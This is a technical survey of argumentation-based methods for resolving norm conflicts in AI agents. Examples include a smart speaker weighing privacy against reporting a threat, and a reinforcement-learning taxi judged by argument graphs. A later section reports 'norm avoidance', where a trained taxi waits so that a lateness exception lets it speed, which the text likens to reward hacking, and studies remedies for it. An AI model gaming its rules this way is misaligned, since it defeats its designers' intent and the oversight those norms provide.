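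The number of dilemmas is a poor measure of progress, because pooling made the choice harder but also added what may be the best option. The legal option requires the speaker to report the threat but not to collect more data. If the law allows it, the speaker may now send the recording to the police and then stop recording, which neither of the earlier extensions permitted.

### Ranking the stakeholders

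The ranking comes from a separate set of rules whose conditions are facts about the situation. The example has three:

- If the device collects user data, the law outranks the maker.
- If there is a critical danger, the law outranks the user.
- If there is no critical danger, the user outranks the law.

When a threat is on record, the law outranks both other stakeholders. The attacks from A2 and A5 on A1 now fail, as does A5's attack on A6. Because A5 is weaker than A1, its attack on A1 is reversed, and A1 defeats A5. Nothing now defeats A1 or A6. A1 defeats A2, which reinstates A3, and only the legal option remains.

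Without a threat, A3 and A5 disappear and the user outranks the law, so the speaker should protect privacy and comply with the GDPR. The fact w3 therefore determines both which duties exist and whose norms prevail, and a false alarm would change both. The agent must also record the absence of a threat as a fact, because if it merely leaves w3 out, neither rule about danger applies and the conflict between A1 and A2 remains unresolved.

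#### Whose argument is it?

A6 uses norms from both the law and the maker, so it isn't obvious how to rank it. An engineer might go by the source of the last norm, which would make A6 the law's argument. Liao and colleagues use a different rule. Let S(A) be the set of stakeholders whose norms argument A uses. For two arguments of the same kind, A outranks B if

S(A) ∖ S(B) is not empty, and every stakeholder in S(A) ∖ S(B) outranks every stakeholder in S(B) ∖ S(A).

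We cross out the stakeholders that the two arguments share and compare the rest. For A6 and A5, we cross out the maker, which leaves the law for A6 and nobody for A5. The law trivially outranks every stakeholder left for A5, because there are none. A6 therefore outranks A5 under any ranking of the stakeholders, and this stage rules out the recording option.

| Top of the ranking | Result by source of the last norm | Result by Liao and colleagues' rule |
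|---|---|---|
| Law | legal | legal |
| User | privacy | privacy |
| Maker | recording | legal if the law comes next, privacy if the user does |

Liao and colleagues work through only the ranking that puts the law first, where the two rules agree. Under their rule, the maker's rank doesn't affect the result in this example, which depends only on whether the law outranks the user.

This is hard to defend, because the advice can depend on which stakeholder supplied a definition that nobody disputes. If the law's own norms had included the definition of doing business in Norway, the GDPR argument would belong to the law alone, and a ranking with the maker first would select the recording option. One repair is to require at least one remaining stakeholder on each side, which makes A5 and A6 equally strong and leaves their conflict open. Going by the last norm is simpler and seems better here,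 because the dispute is about the duties, not the registration.

#### Ranking does not just pick from a list

Ranking can produce an extension that did not exist before. Liao and colleagues show this by removing the GDPR norm, which leaves the speaker with the privacy and recording options, minus A6. When the law is ranked first, the result is to comply with the law and report the threat, a combination found in neither option. Their method requires only that a set be an extension of the graph after the ranking has changed the arrows. An earlier method by Gerhard Brewka also required the set to be an extension of the original graph, so it would give no answer here. If stakeholders have approved a list of options in advance, the engineer should check whether the ranked result is on it.

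#### When to stop

An agent does not have to go through every stage. For urgent decisions, as in a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues suggest starting with the simplest stage and improving the recommendation until the deadline. In sensitive applications, stakeholders may prefer to accept the first result that contains no dilemma. This avoids ranking the stakeholders unnecessarily, and may also avoid combining one stakeholder's norms with a rival's judgements.

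If several extensions remain after the ranking, one suggestion is to pass on the obligations from as many of them as possible without creating a dilemma. That would not help with the speaker's three options, because any two of them conflict.

### Choosing by values

In a value-based framework, an audience ranks the values that arguments promote rather than the sources of the arguments. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019), in *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, illustrate this with Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The argument for working in summer is that those without food in winter will die, and the argument for playing is that it is pleasant. An audience that ranks life above pleasure chooses to work.

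Bench-Capon and Modgil make the preference for work over play an argument that attacks the attack from play on work, not the argument for play. If someone then proves unable to work, the argument for work fails and the argument for play becomes acceptable again. It would have stayed rejected if the preference had attacked it directly.

Since preferences are now arguments, people can argue about them too. A community of pleasure-lovers might rank a short and merry life above a long one. Bench-Capon and Modgil answer with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts survival before pleasure of this kind. That may settle extreme cases, but it is much less clear how the hierarchy ranks a household's privacy against an uncertain threat.

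#### One order for each situation

The Jiminy's ranking depends on the situation. An engineer might want the same effect from values, by giving each argument one fixed value and ordering the values differently in each situation. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, tested how often this method can reproduce a given table of which attacks succeed in which situation. Excluding arguments that attack themselves, they checked every case with three arguments and up to three situations, and random samples of larger cases. With three arguments, the method worked for 54.9% of the cases with one situation, 10.5% with two and 1.51% with three. With five arguments and two situations, it worked for about 0.003%.

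One reason is that an attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds, so no ordering of the values can make it fail. These figures weight every possible case equally, and graphs of real norms may fit more often. Sadowski and Chudziak also provide a fast test that an engineer can run on a particular table before relying on values.

### Weights and a budget for ignored attacks

Baldi and colleagues attach numbers to the facts and let the user set a budget for ignoring attacks. In their example, a care robot brings medication to a patient who refuses it. The risk of physical harm without the medication scores 7 out of 10, and the strength of the refusal scores 9. With a budget of zero there are two stable extensions, one in which the robot follows the principle of beneficence and gives the medication, and one in which it respects the patient's autonomy and does not.

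A budget of 7 allows a third extension that accepts both principles. But the robot cannot carry it out, because it would have to both give the medication and not give it. The useful output is the pair of weights, 7 for giving and 9 for not giving. Baldi and colleagues read these as a slight recommendation to respect the refusal, but leave the final choice to a person.

That recommendation assumes that the risk of harm and the firmness of a refusal can be measured on the same scale. The patient also has reduced mental capacity, which raises the risk score but does not lower the weight of the refusal, although many people would think it should. The budget also needs care because Baldi and colleagues' program compares it only with the weight of the heaviest ignored attack, so a budget of 7 allows the program to ignore any number of attacks with weight 7.

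A budget is more helpful when a graph has no stable extension at all, as with the three witnesses who call each other unreliable. With the weights Baldi and colleagues use, Anna's attack on Ben weighs 2, Ben's on Carl 1 and Carl's on Anna 4. A budget of 1 is enough to ignore Ben's attack. Carl's argument is then unattacked, so it is accepted. It defeats Anna's, which is the only argument attacking Ben's, so Ben's is accepted too.

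### Choosing step by step

Accepting only the arguments that all extensions share avoids the choice, but for the speaker it leaves only A4 and the facts, which contain no obligations. Dauphin, Cramer and van der Torre (2018), in *Abstract and Concrete Decision Graphs for Choosing Extensions of Argumentation Frameworks*, add that such a set may fail to defend its own members. They propose reaching a single extension in small steps. A *decision step* rules out at least one extension, while a *reasoning step* only identifies what the remaining ones have in common.

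For the speaker, accepting A4 is a reasoning step, while accepting or rejecting A2 is a decision. Accepting A2 leaves only the privacy option. Rejecting it leaves the recording and legal options. Both contain A3, so the duty to report follows by reasoning, and the only remaining decision is between A5 and A6.

Dauphin and colleagues do not say which extension to choose, and they leave open whether their graphs can support practical decisions. Still, the steps suggest how to ask a person to choose. The speaker needs to ask at most two questions. The first is whether to protect privacy. If the answer is no, the second is whether to keep collecting data without permission. Before asking the first, the speaker should explain that a "no" commits it to reporting the threat.

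### Two methods from graph theory and ranking

*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) treats each norm as an argument and every conflict as mutual. A program colours the graph so that no two conflicting norms share a colour. Norms of the same colour can defend themselves against any attack because every conflict runs both ways. The program keeps the colour with the most important norms, judged by a policy such as preferring norms that are more recent, more specific or issued by a higher authority.

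One possible colouring of the speaker's pooled graph groups A1, A3 and A6 together and gives A2 and A5 their own colours. If the law is the highest authority, the program would keep the first group, which is the legal option. A different policy could select A2 alone, even though A6 is compatible with it, so Joyce adds a version that completes the selected set.

*Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Skiba, Rienstra and colleagues, 2025) ranks all sets of arguments by how close they come to being acceptable. This does not break ties between extensions, because they all share the top rank. It helps when an agent must act and every option faces an unanswered objection. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob must choose between Berlin, which Bob has already visited, and Argentina, which is expensive and requires a flight that Alice fears. No extension contains either destination,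 but Berlin comes closer to being acceptable because they have to disregard only one objection to go there. A speaker that has lost its internet connection and must breach some duty whatever it does could compare its options similarly.

### The same graph under different methods

Suppose the stakeholders agree that public safety matters most, followed by legality and then privacy. We label A3 and A5 with safety, A1 and A6 with legality, and A2 with privacy. Because safety ranks highest, the attacks of A2 and A6 on A5 fail, while A5 defeats A1, A2 and A6. The speaker should therefore report the threat and keep collecting data without permission.

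Someone may object that the maker's norm on collecting data serves the maker's commercial interests rather than safety. If we relabel A5 to reflect this and rank commercial interests last, A6 defeats A5, A1 defeats A2, and the legal option wins.

| Method | What someone has to supply | Result for the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder ranking | the rules above, with a threat | legal |
| Values | A5 serves safety, which comes first | recording |
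| Values | A5 serves commercial interests, which come last | legal |
| Graph colouring | a policy that puts the law first | legal, with the colouring above |
| Extension ranking | nothing more | all three options remain |
| Decision steps | a person's answers | the option the person chooses |

The two rows on values have the same order of safety, legality and privacy, and differ only in the label on one argument. Stakeholders who negotiate the order of values should therefore negotiate the labels too.

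When a person makes the choice, it may help to show which duties the options share. The legal option shares the duty to report with the recording option and the duty to comply with the GDPR with the privacy option. The recording and privacy options share no duties, so the legal option is a natural compromise, though not necessarily the right answer. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) offers a more formal way to measure agreement between agents who apply different rankings of values to the same arguments.

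### Who sets the ranking

Liao and colleagues assume the ranking rules are given and say only that their source depends on the application. They suggest some could come from private international law, which has rules for deciding whose law applies to a cross-border case. For a consumer device, the maker would probably write the rules unless someone prevents it, and could then rank itself first without changing any other stakeholder's norms.

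Liao and colleagues prevent a classification from triggering a ranking that then protects it from attack. Suppose the law outranks the user whenever there is a threat. One of the law's norms counts the recorded words as a threat, while a user norm counts them as television drama, and the drama classification attacks the threat classification but not the reverse. Without a safeguard, the threat classification could give the law priority and so block this attack. Liao and colleagues therefore require it to survive first in a smaller graph that does not yet apply the new ranking, and the drama classification defeats it there. The smaller graph contains only facts, constitutive norms and ranking rules.

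The safeguard is weaker if the two classifications attack each other. Each then appears in a separate extension, and one of these extensions still contains the ranking that favours the law.

#### Withholding a norm

The speaker example also shows that a stakeholder can gain by leaving out a norm. A6 exists only because the maker supplied the norm about doing business in Norway. If the maker omits this norm and ranks first, A5 defeats both A1 and A2, and the speaker has to collect data without permission. If the norm is included, Liao and colleagues' rule would reject A5 even when the maker ranks first. The engineer can remove this incentive by taking definitions from a source that no single stakeholder controls and by ranking arguments by their last norm.

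#### Overstating a preference

Asking people how much they care does not solve the problem either. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that an act is permissible if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would justify it. Their method compares the strongest individual reasons without adding reasons together, so many weak objections cannot outweigh one strong one.

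In their example, a household agent knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell their partner. The smoker's claim to privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's claim to autonomy a weight of 2, so the agent keeps the secret. If the partner had stated a weight of 4, the agent would have told them. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate their stated preferences to control which arguments win. They expect that designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from context, which gives that control to the designers.

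#### Choosing which perspectives count

A subtler method changes only which perspectives are active, keeping the same arguments and rankings. *Choosing the Lens* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) gives the example of someone who proposes a change to a software service and can influence which reviewers assess it. In the paper's model, the arguments of an inactive perspective stay in the graph, but their attacks fail, and the arguments they attack defeat them instead.

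They show that someone can win by silencing their own side. The following case has the same structure as their worked example:

- The maker wants the speaker to keep recording.
- Another of the maker's norms says that it should shut down for an update.
- The user wants it to stay on in private mode.
- The law forbids private mode in an emergency.

The arguments for shutting down and for private mode attack each other, and both attack the argument for recording. When every perspective is active, the argument for recording is not accepted under any ranking, because only the argument for private mode can defeat the one for shutting down, and whenever it is strong enough to do so, it also defeats the argument for recording. If the maker's perspective is deactivated and the law ranks above the user and the user above the maker, the maker's objection to recording fails, the law's argument defeats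 the one for private mode, and the speaker keeps recording.

Sadowski and Chudziak prove that, when certain perspectives are mandatory, it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of active perspectives gets a target argument accepted under grounded semantics. This holds even if all perspectives have equal priority. Grounded extensions are quick to compute, so the difficulty comes entirely from choosing the perspectives. The proof translates a standard logic problem into a graph with two perspectives for each true-or-false variable, and activating one of them sets the variable's value.

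This result offers little protection against manipulation. It concerns the worst case as the number of perspectives grows, but a device with three stakeholders has only eight combinations to try. Even twenty optional perspectives give just over a million combinations, and each needs only a fast calculation. Solvers also handle many large NP-complete problems in practice. A manipulator needs to succeed only once and can take as long as they like before the device ships.

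The numbers for the speaker are also small enough that an auditor can run all eight combinations of active perspectives and all six strict rankings of the stakeholders, then repeat this with each norm removed in turn. If the advice changes when one stakeholder is muted or one definition is missing, the stakeholders should agree on that point before anyone relies on the result.

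## Training an agent with the graph: the autonomous taxi

The Jiminy consults the stakeholders' norms before the agent acts. Alcaraz moves this reasoning into a training phase. His system, π-NoCCHIO, lets an agent act in a simulation and then uses an argumentation graph to judge whether the outcome violates a norm. The agent learns from these verdicts which actions to avoid. (π is the usual symbol for a policy, the rule by which a trained agent chooses its actions.)

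### Why judge after the act

One reason for the change is uncertainty. An act that looks permissible may turn out badly or lead to a situation in which every option violates a norm. An agent that checks one act at a time cannot account for cases where a small violation now would prevent a worse one later. If the judge evaluates only outcomes, the arguments don't need probabilities, because the agent tries the same act many times during training and learns how often it ends in a violation.

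Another reason is delay, since the agent has to wait while the Jiminy builds arguments and computes an extension. Computing the extension may be a small part of this delay. Alcaraz computed the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 arrows in 6 milliseconds on average, but he gives no such figure for building the arguments. Training also repeats the calculation many times. At 6 milliseconds per norm, judging three norms at each of 2,000,000 steps would take ten hours. That time is worth spending if many devices then use the same trained policy.

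The third reason is privacy. If the stakeholders' avatars are inside the device, anyone who breaks into it can read or alter their norms. The maker can remove the avatars after training. If the agent later causes an accident, investigators could reconnect them to find out which norms applied at the time. Alcaraz thinks reconnecting them should require something like a search warrant.

Training an agent with the graph also has drawbacks. The reconnected graph can show that a norm applied, but not why the trained agent chose to act as it did. A new norm has no effect until the agent has trained with it, whereas an engineer can add one directly to the Jiminy's stored norms. An agent that learns by trial and error also has to break norms to learn, so it needs a realistic simulation. The smart speaker, for instance, should not practise by sending real households' recordings to the police.

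### A taxi stopped beside a car park

In π-NoCCHIO, the stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies, not about what the agent should do. Each norm has its own graph. The norm is one of the nodes, and the stakeholders supply exceptions to it and objections to those exceptions.

In Alcaraz's example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road at 16:23. The stakeholders are the taxi company and law enforcement, and the norm forbids stopping on the road. A program first extracts facts from the taxi's data: it has stopped, it is on a road, it is in service, and a car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces. Constitutive norms then turn these facts into arguments. The full graph has five arguments, three of which hold in this situation:

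| Argument | Supplied by | Defeats | Holds here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping on the road is forbidden. | both | nothing | yes |
| The vehicle is a taxi. | company | the norm | yes |
| The taxi is not in service. | company | "The vehicle is a taxi" | no |
| There is a parking space nearby. | law enforcement | "The vehicle is a taxi" | yes |
| This is a high-speed road. | law enforcement | "The vehicle is a taxi" | no |

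Taxis have an exception because they need to let customers in and out, but the exception doesn't apply if they could park nearby. The three arguments that hold form a chain like the one about the teenager in the smart home, so the grounded extension contains the argument about parking and the norm it reinstates.

The judge returns −1 if the norm is in the extension and the agent has not complied with it, and 0 otherwise. The taxi has stopped, so the verdict is −1. The norm against speeding also applies, because law enforcement allows no exceptions in cities, but a stationary taxi complies with it, so that verdict is 0 and the total is −1.

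The rule for undecided norms is less convincing. If two arguments defeat each other and a ranking of the stakeholders does not settle the matter, the judge returns 0, as if the norm did not apply. The agent then learns to ignore a norm whenever the stakeholders cannot agree about an exception. For serious norms, an engineer could make the judge return −1 instead.

### From verdicts to a choice

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called a reward, and it gradually learns to predict the total reward that follows each action in each situation. Alcaraz's agent, which builds on earlier work by Emery Neufeld, makes a second prediction as well, for violations. He calls the two predictions Q_R and Q_V. After taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching state *s′*, the agent updates the second one as follows:

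Q_V(s, a) ← Q_V(s, a) + α [v + γ max Q_V(s′, a′) − Q_V(s, a)]

Here *v* is the judge's verdict, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far each experience shifts the prediction, and the discount factor γ sets how much future verdicts count. An act that leads to a violation in one of every ten attempts ends up with a Q_V of about −0.1. An act that is harmless in itself but makes a later violation unavoidable also gets a negative value, so the agent takes future violations into account.

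Alcaraz recommends a γ of 1 for violations in tasks of limited length, so that distant violations count in full, but he reports using 0.99 in his own experiments. With a γ of 0.99, a violation sixty steps away counts about 55% as much as an immediate one, so an agent that cannot avoid a violation has a reason to postpone it.

Suppose the taxi has finished training and a customer is waiting at the roadside. The speed limit is 50 kph, and there is a parking space nearby. Alcaraz gives these illustrative predictions:

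| Action | Expected reward (Q_R) | Expected violations (Q_V) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | +100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 kph | +40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 kph | +60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 kph | +80 | −1 |

The agent first keeps the actions with the best Q_V, which are driving at 30 and at 50 kph. It then picks the one with the higher reward, so it drives to the parking space at 50 kph. This method is called *lexicographic* selection because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

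Under lexicographic selection, no reward can make up for an additional expected violation. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation would be simpler, but it would not guarantee this. With a penalty of 50, stopping on the road would score 50 and driving at 50 kph would score 60, so the taxi would still drive. But the score for driving includes a 40-point deduction for keeping the customer waiting. If the company doubled that deduction, driving at 50 kph would score only 20, and the taxi would stop on the road.

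It has its own weakness when outcomes are uncertain. In real traffic, almost any manoeuvre has some chance of ending in a violation. If one route has a 1% chance and another a 1.1% chance, the agent takes the first, however much longer it is. Alcaraz offers a variant with a tolerance margin, which also keeps any action whose Q_V is within a set distance of the best. A margin of 0.01 would let the agent choose between these two routes by their reward, but a margin of 1 would keep all four actions in the table, and the taxi would stop on the road.

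The margin applies to each decision separately, so it does not limit the total number of violations. An agent that has just used its margin to drive over one stretch of pavement can use it again at the next.

When every option violates some norm, the agent picks the one with the fewest expected violations. In the basic version all norms count equally, so the agent treats two trivial violations as worse than one serious one. Alcaraz suggests giving the norms weights or ranking them, which again raises the question of who sets the weights.

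### Turning arguments into a reward

The idea of a judge comes from *AJAR* (Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues, 2023), a system for distributing energy responsibly in a smart grid. It has one judge for each moral value, such as affordability or environmental sustainability. Each judge has a graph with arguments for and against the view that the agent's action respected that value. If the grounded extension contains *p* arguments in favour and *c* against, the judge can give this reward:

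p / (p + c), or ½ if there are none of either kind

Three accepted arguments in favour and one against give a reward of 0.75. Chaput's *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* (2022), a chapter of his doctoral thesis, points out that this formula does not reflect some improvements. An action with no arguments against it scores 1 whether it has three in favour or four.

Chaput compared five such formulas and three ways to combine the judges' rewards: taking the average, taking the lowest, or picking one at random, with lower rewards more likely to be picked. Taking the lowest makes the agent focus on the value it respects least. But if a badly designed graph never gives a reward above 0.2, the agent may learn nothing about the other values. Random selection reduces this problem. With rewards of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, it picks the lowest 75% of the time.

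The smaller simulation had 20 households, 5 offices and a school, and the larger one had 80 households, 20 offices and a school. Over ten runs of each scenario, the average reward ended above 0.9 with every formula and every way of combining the judges. It stayed that high even when Chaput switched judges on or off during training.

This shows that agents can learn from rewards of this kind. It is weaker evidence that they behaved well, because they were scored on the same rewards that trained them. One of the best-scoring formulas, min(1, (1 + p)/(1 + c)), gives the full reward of 1 to an action that no argument favours or opposes.

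AJAR then combines the moral rewards with the agent's ordinary reward, so a good enough result on one can make up for a poor result on another. Alcaraz accepts such compromises between moral values but not for norms, which he treats as obligations, so π-NoCCHIO predicts norm violations separately.

### What the taxis learned

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a ten-by-ten grid of roads, pavements and walls. The taxi has 60 steps to collect a passenger and reach a building, which earns 100 points. At each step it chooses one of four directions and whether to go slow or fast. It loses 1 point for a slow step and half a point for a fast one. One of the two passengers is waiting on the road. The taxi loses 5 more points if it collects the other, but doing so counts as stopping at a parking space.

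Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The taxi company's exceptions allow a taxi to speed when it is late, which means that it has a passenger in the evening. The agents trained for 2,000,000 steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop processor. Alcaraz tried four versions of the task:

| Version | What is different | Best reward without a violation | What the trained agents did |
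|---|---|---|---|
| A | the basic task | 79 | earned 77 without violations |
| B | time costs nothing before the pick-up, which earns a bonus | 140.5 | earned 140.5 without violations |
| C | the speeding norm is sometimes forced to apply, with a probability of 10% | not given | complied, even when the norm was forced |
| D | crossing one pavement square saves a long detour | not given | the strict agent kept to the road; the agent with a margin of 1 took the short cut |

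In version D, the tolerant agent earned more than the strict one but committed one violation. Version C tests a feature that lets a person override the stakeholders by marking a norm as on or off. Alcaraz notes that an attacker could misuse this feature, and suggests leaving the most sensitive norms out of it.

The agents broke norms during training, partly because at least 10% of their actions were random. In version B, the average reward fell for a while as violations became rarer. The agent had discovered the bonus for the passenger on the road, then learned that stopping there was a violation, and only later found the other passenger.

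Such behaviour is easy to study on a small grid because the best possible score is known and a researcher can follow every move. Alcaraz could thus explain why the agent lost two points in version A. The agent could not tell exactly when morning would end, so it took a step back instead of collecting the passenger.

The results provide little evidence about how a real taxi would perform. The grid supplies the facts directly, while a real taxi would have to extract them from camera images and maps, and every mistake would lead to wrong verdicts. The agent also learns a separate prediction for each state and action, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. Real applications would need neural networks, and Alcaraz says his system is not guaranteed to still learn properly with them.

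The experiments also barely test the main reason for judging after the act. Apart from the random overrides in version C, Alcaraz describes no chance events in the grid, so the taxi's moves have predictable results. He compared only two agents, which shared a judge but had different tolerance margins. Without an agent that ignored the norms, or one that received a fixed penalty for violations, we can't tell how much the design improved the results.

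### Learning the graphs from data

People wrote the taxi's graphs by hand, which carries the risks of hand-drawn arrows. A manufacturer may have the resources for this work, but most users do not. Alcaraz therefore developed ARIA, a program that derives a graph from records of past decisions. For each norm, the records would show the circumstances and whether people treated the norm as binding.

Each possible fact, such as "the road is clear", becomes an argument, and a target argument stands for the decision. A graph predicts "yes" when the target is in its grounded extension. The program starts with the target alone and searches for better graphs by changing one arrow at a time. It selects the graph with the fewest wrong predictions and breaks ties by selecting the one with the fewest arrows.

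Alcaraz trained ARIA on 70% of each of six standard datasets and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. He compared it with a support vector machine, a common classification method that does not produce a graph of reasons.

| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US Congress | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% |
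| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Wine | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| Thyroid cancer | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| Average | 89.5% | 91.5% |

ARIA's higher average depends entirely on the heart disease data. Without it, the support vector machine averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. The lower accuracy may be acceptable in return for a graph that people can inspect. Two variants of ARIA, one with arguments for missing facts and one with support links, averaged 91.1% and 91.4%.

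None of these datasets is about norms. The closest test used 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom an autonomous car should spare in an accident. Basic ARIA and the variant with support links each produced a graph that was 98.4% accurate, but the reasons in the two graphs differ. In one case, the car can spare two people who are crossing legally or five who are crossing illegally. Both graphs lead to sparing the two. In the basic graph, the reasons are that the two are crossing legally and that the number of children is the same either way. In the graph with support links, the only reason is the legal crossing, and nothing in that graph can override it.

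Two graphs can therefore predict decisions equally well but include different exceptions. When the agent meets new cases, the graphs may produce different verdicts. Before using a learned graph, an engineer should show the stakeholders some cases where equally accurate graphs differ.

Alcaraz tested ARIA and π-NoCCHIO separately, so there is no result yet for an agent trained with learned graphs.

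### When an agent creates its own exceptions

The perfect score in version B is misleading. The taxi waited to fetch its passenger until evening, when having a passenger would count as being late, and then drove fast. This violated no norm, but the exception is meant to help taxis that are running late, not to reward them for waiting.

Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. It resembles reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designer wanted. Here the agent completes its task, but it gets round a norm by making an exception apply. This is not a violation, so counting violations cannot reveal the problem. Alcaraz compares it to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

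Under Alcaraz's definition, using an exception does not count as avoidance in two cases. In the first, something other than the agent triggered the exception, and no compliant way to reach the goal was left. In the second, the agent triggered the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal that it could not reach otherwise.

His remedies add further predictions, including how likely each action is to make an exception apply. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. Alcaraz built three versions and tested them on six small cases:

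| Agent | What it does after minimising violations | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | does not consider norms at all | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | avoids using exceptions it is responsible for, then maximises reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | also prefers to reach its goals, and to do so without using any exception | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | as Lex-C, but accepts an exception that arose while it pursued another goal in a compliant way | 6 of 6 |

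Lex is not enough when an obstacle blocks the road, which allows a car to drive on the pavement, but there is also a longer route. Under Lex, the car takes the pavement because it did not cause the obstruction. Under Lex-C, it takes the longer route. Lex-C fails when sharing energy with its neighbours qualifies a household to buy more from the national grid. Under Lex-C, the household shares the energy but then does not buy any, although it had a good reason for sharing, whereas under Lex-O it does both.

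Lex-O's perfect result is encouraging, but the test was narrow. Alcaraz wrote the definition, the cases and the correct answers himself, each case has at most nine states, and he did not repeat the taxi experiment with the remedies. Lex-C and Lex-O also need a list of the agent's goals, and whoever writes that list can change the verdict. In one case, a tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds because it is late. The correct behaviour is to leave on time, unless serving more passengers at a busy stop is one of the tram's official goals. In that case, the tram may wait, but it should make up the time by shortening its next stop.

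Sometimes it is easier to repair the graph. Chaput discusses an imaginary AJAR agent that hoards energy to earn praise for giving it away later. The designer can add the argument "the agent hoarded energy in the previous step" to defeat the argument "the agent was generous". Similarly, "the taxi waited without a good reason" could defeat "the taxi is late", if the program records how long the taxi waited. Everyone can inspect such a repair, but it only closes a loophole that somebody has already noticed. Alcaraz's remedies can catch loopholes that nobody has noticed, but not those that agents open for one another, because each agent is responsible only for the exceptions it triggers itself.

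## Building the graph from text and testing it for errors

Most stakeholders have text, such as a privacy policy, a statute or a product manual, but neither norms written in symbols nor records of past decisions from which a program like ARIA could learn. Someone has to turn the text into arguments and attacks. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) note in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* that dependence on hand-made knowledge bases and rules has often limited the practical use of argumentation. Researchers now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to write a first draft of the arguments and attacks.

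### What the model drafts and what the solver decides

Han and colleagues divide the work into four stages: forming the arguments and their relations, assigning strengths or priorities, computing which arguments are accepted, and turning the result into a decision. A language model usually does the first stage and often the second. A solver does the third, and either a fixed rule or the model does the fourth.

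Vasileiou and colleagues give a medical example of this division. A draft graph supports recommending a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. A physician then adds that the patient has a contraindication. The solver recomputes the whole graph, and the recommendation may change without the model writing anything new.

Many of these systems compute scores instead of extensions. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, present one that takes a claim such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", asks a model for arguments on both sides, and asks it how confident it is in each. If a claim has attackers but no supporters, its final score under one common rule is

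starting score × (1 − strength of attacker 1) × (1 − strength of attacker 2) × …

A claim that starts at 0.5 and has one attacker of strength 0.5 ends at 0.25. Users can change the scores or add arguments. This scoring method suits yes-or-no claims, but the speaker could not tell from a score for each duty which duties can be accepted together.

It is safer to ask a model for norms and a table of contraries, and have an ordinary program build the speaker's graph from them, than to ask the model to draft the nodes and arrows directly. Each arrow then follows from an entry that a person can read and correct. The model still has to make the hard judgements. The speaker's five possible duties form twenty ordered pairs, and for each pair the model must decide whether the first duty counts against the second.

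### How accurate the drafts are

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists the claims in a text, picks out the main conclusion, and looks for claims that support or attack it. It then repeats this search for each of those claims. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time and got 80.6% of the relations right. The second figure leaves out arguments in which the system and the textbook had fewer than two claims in common.

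It did much worse on two standard collections. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a system misses links or reports links that don't exist.

| Text | Links, from the raw text | Links, given the correct claims | Earlier trained system, from the raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 20.8 | 51.5 | 39.7 |
| Student essays | 0.4 | 22.9 | 55.7 |

The first column understates what the system can do, because a claim counted as found only if it matched the reference exactly. The second column avoids this problem, but the score for essays is still low. On the abstracts, the system scores nearly twelve points higher than the earlier one, but the comparison is uneven because the earlier system had to find the claims itself.

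Pirozelli and colleagues also found that results varied considerably between runs on the same text, and they suggest generating several graphs and choosing the most coherent. An engineer can also use the variation by first checking the arrows that appear in only some of the graphs.

The system also has a limitation for norms because it does not allow loops. If it finds one while attaching leftover claims, it merges the claims involved. This makes sense for one author's reasoning, where a conclusion should not support its own premise. But the speaker's duties to comply with the law and to protect privacy defeat each other, which forms a loop, so the system would have to drop an arrow or merge the two opposing duties.

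Models seem to find it harder to recover attacks and supports from longer texts. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024 on this task. With three worked examples, the models averaged an F1 of 0.71 (out of 1) on online debates of about 13 arguments. On the play *Twelve Angry Men*, they averaged 0.70 for the act with 11 arguments, but only 0.54 and 0.45 for the acts with 33 and 39. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are out of date, but it is still worth testing whether a new model does worse on longer texts.

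### Whether a second model catches the mistakes

A common safeguard is to have another model review the draft. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) compared such a reviewer with an ordinary program that checks the form of a graph. The study took 112 short texts with graphs annotated by people and made 404 copies with one defect each.

| | Model as reviewer | Ordinary program |
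|---|---|---|
| Found a missing field | 96% | 100% |
| Found a duplicate identifier | 100% | 100% |
| Found a link to a node that does not exist | 100% | 100% |
| Found a loop of supports | 97% | 100% |
| Objected to a correct graph | 9.8% | 0% |
| Changed its verdict on the same correct graph | 6.2% | 0% |
| Typical time | 2.8 seconds | about 1 millisecond |

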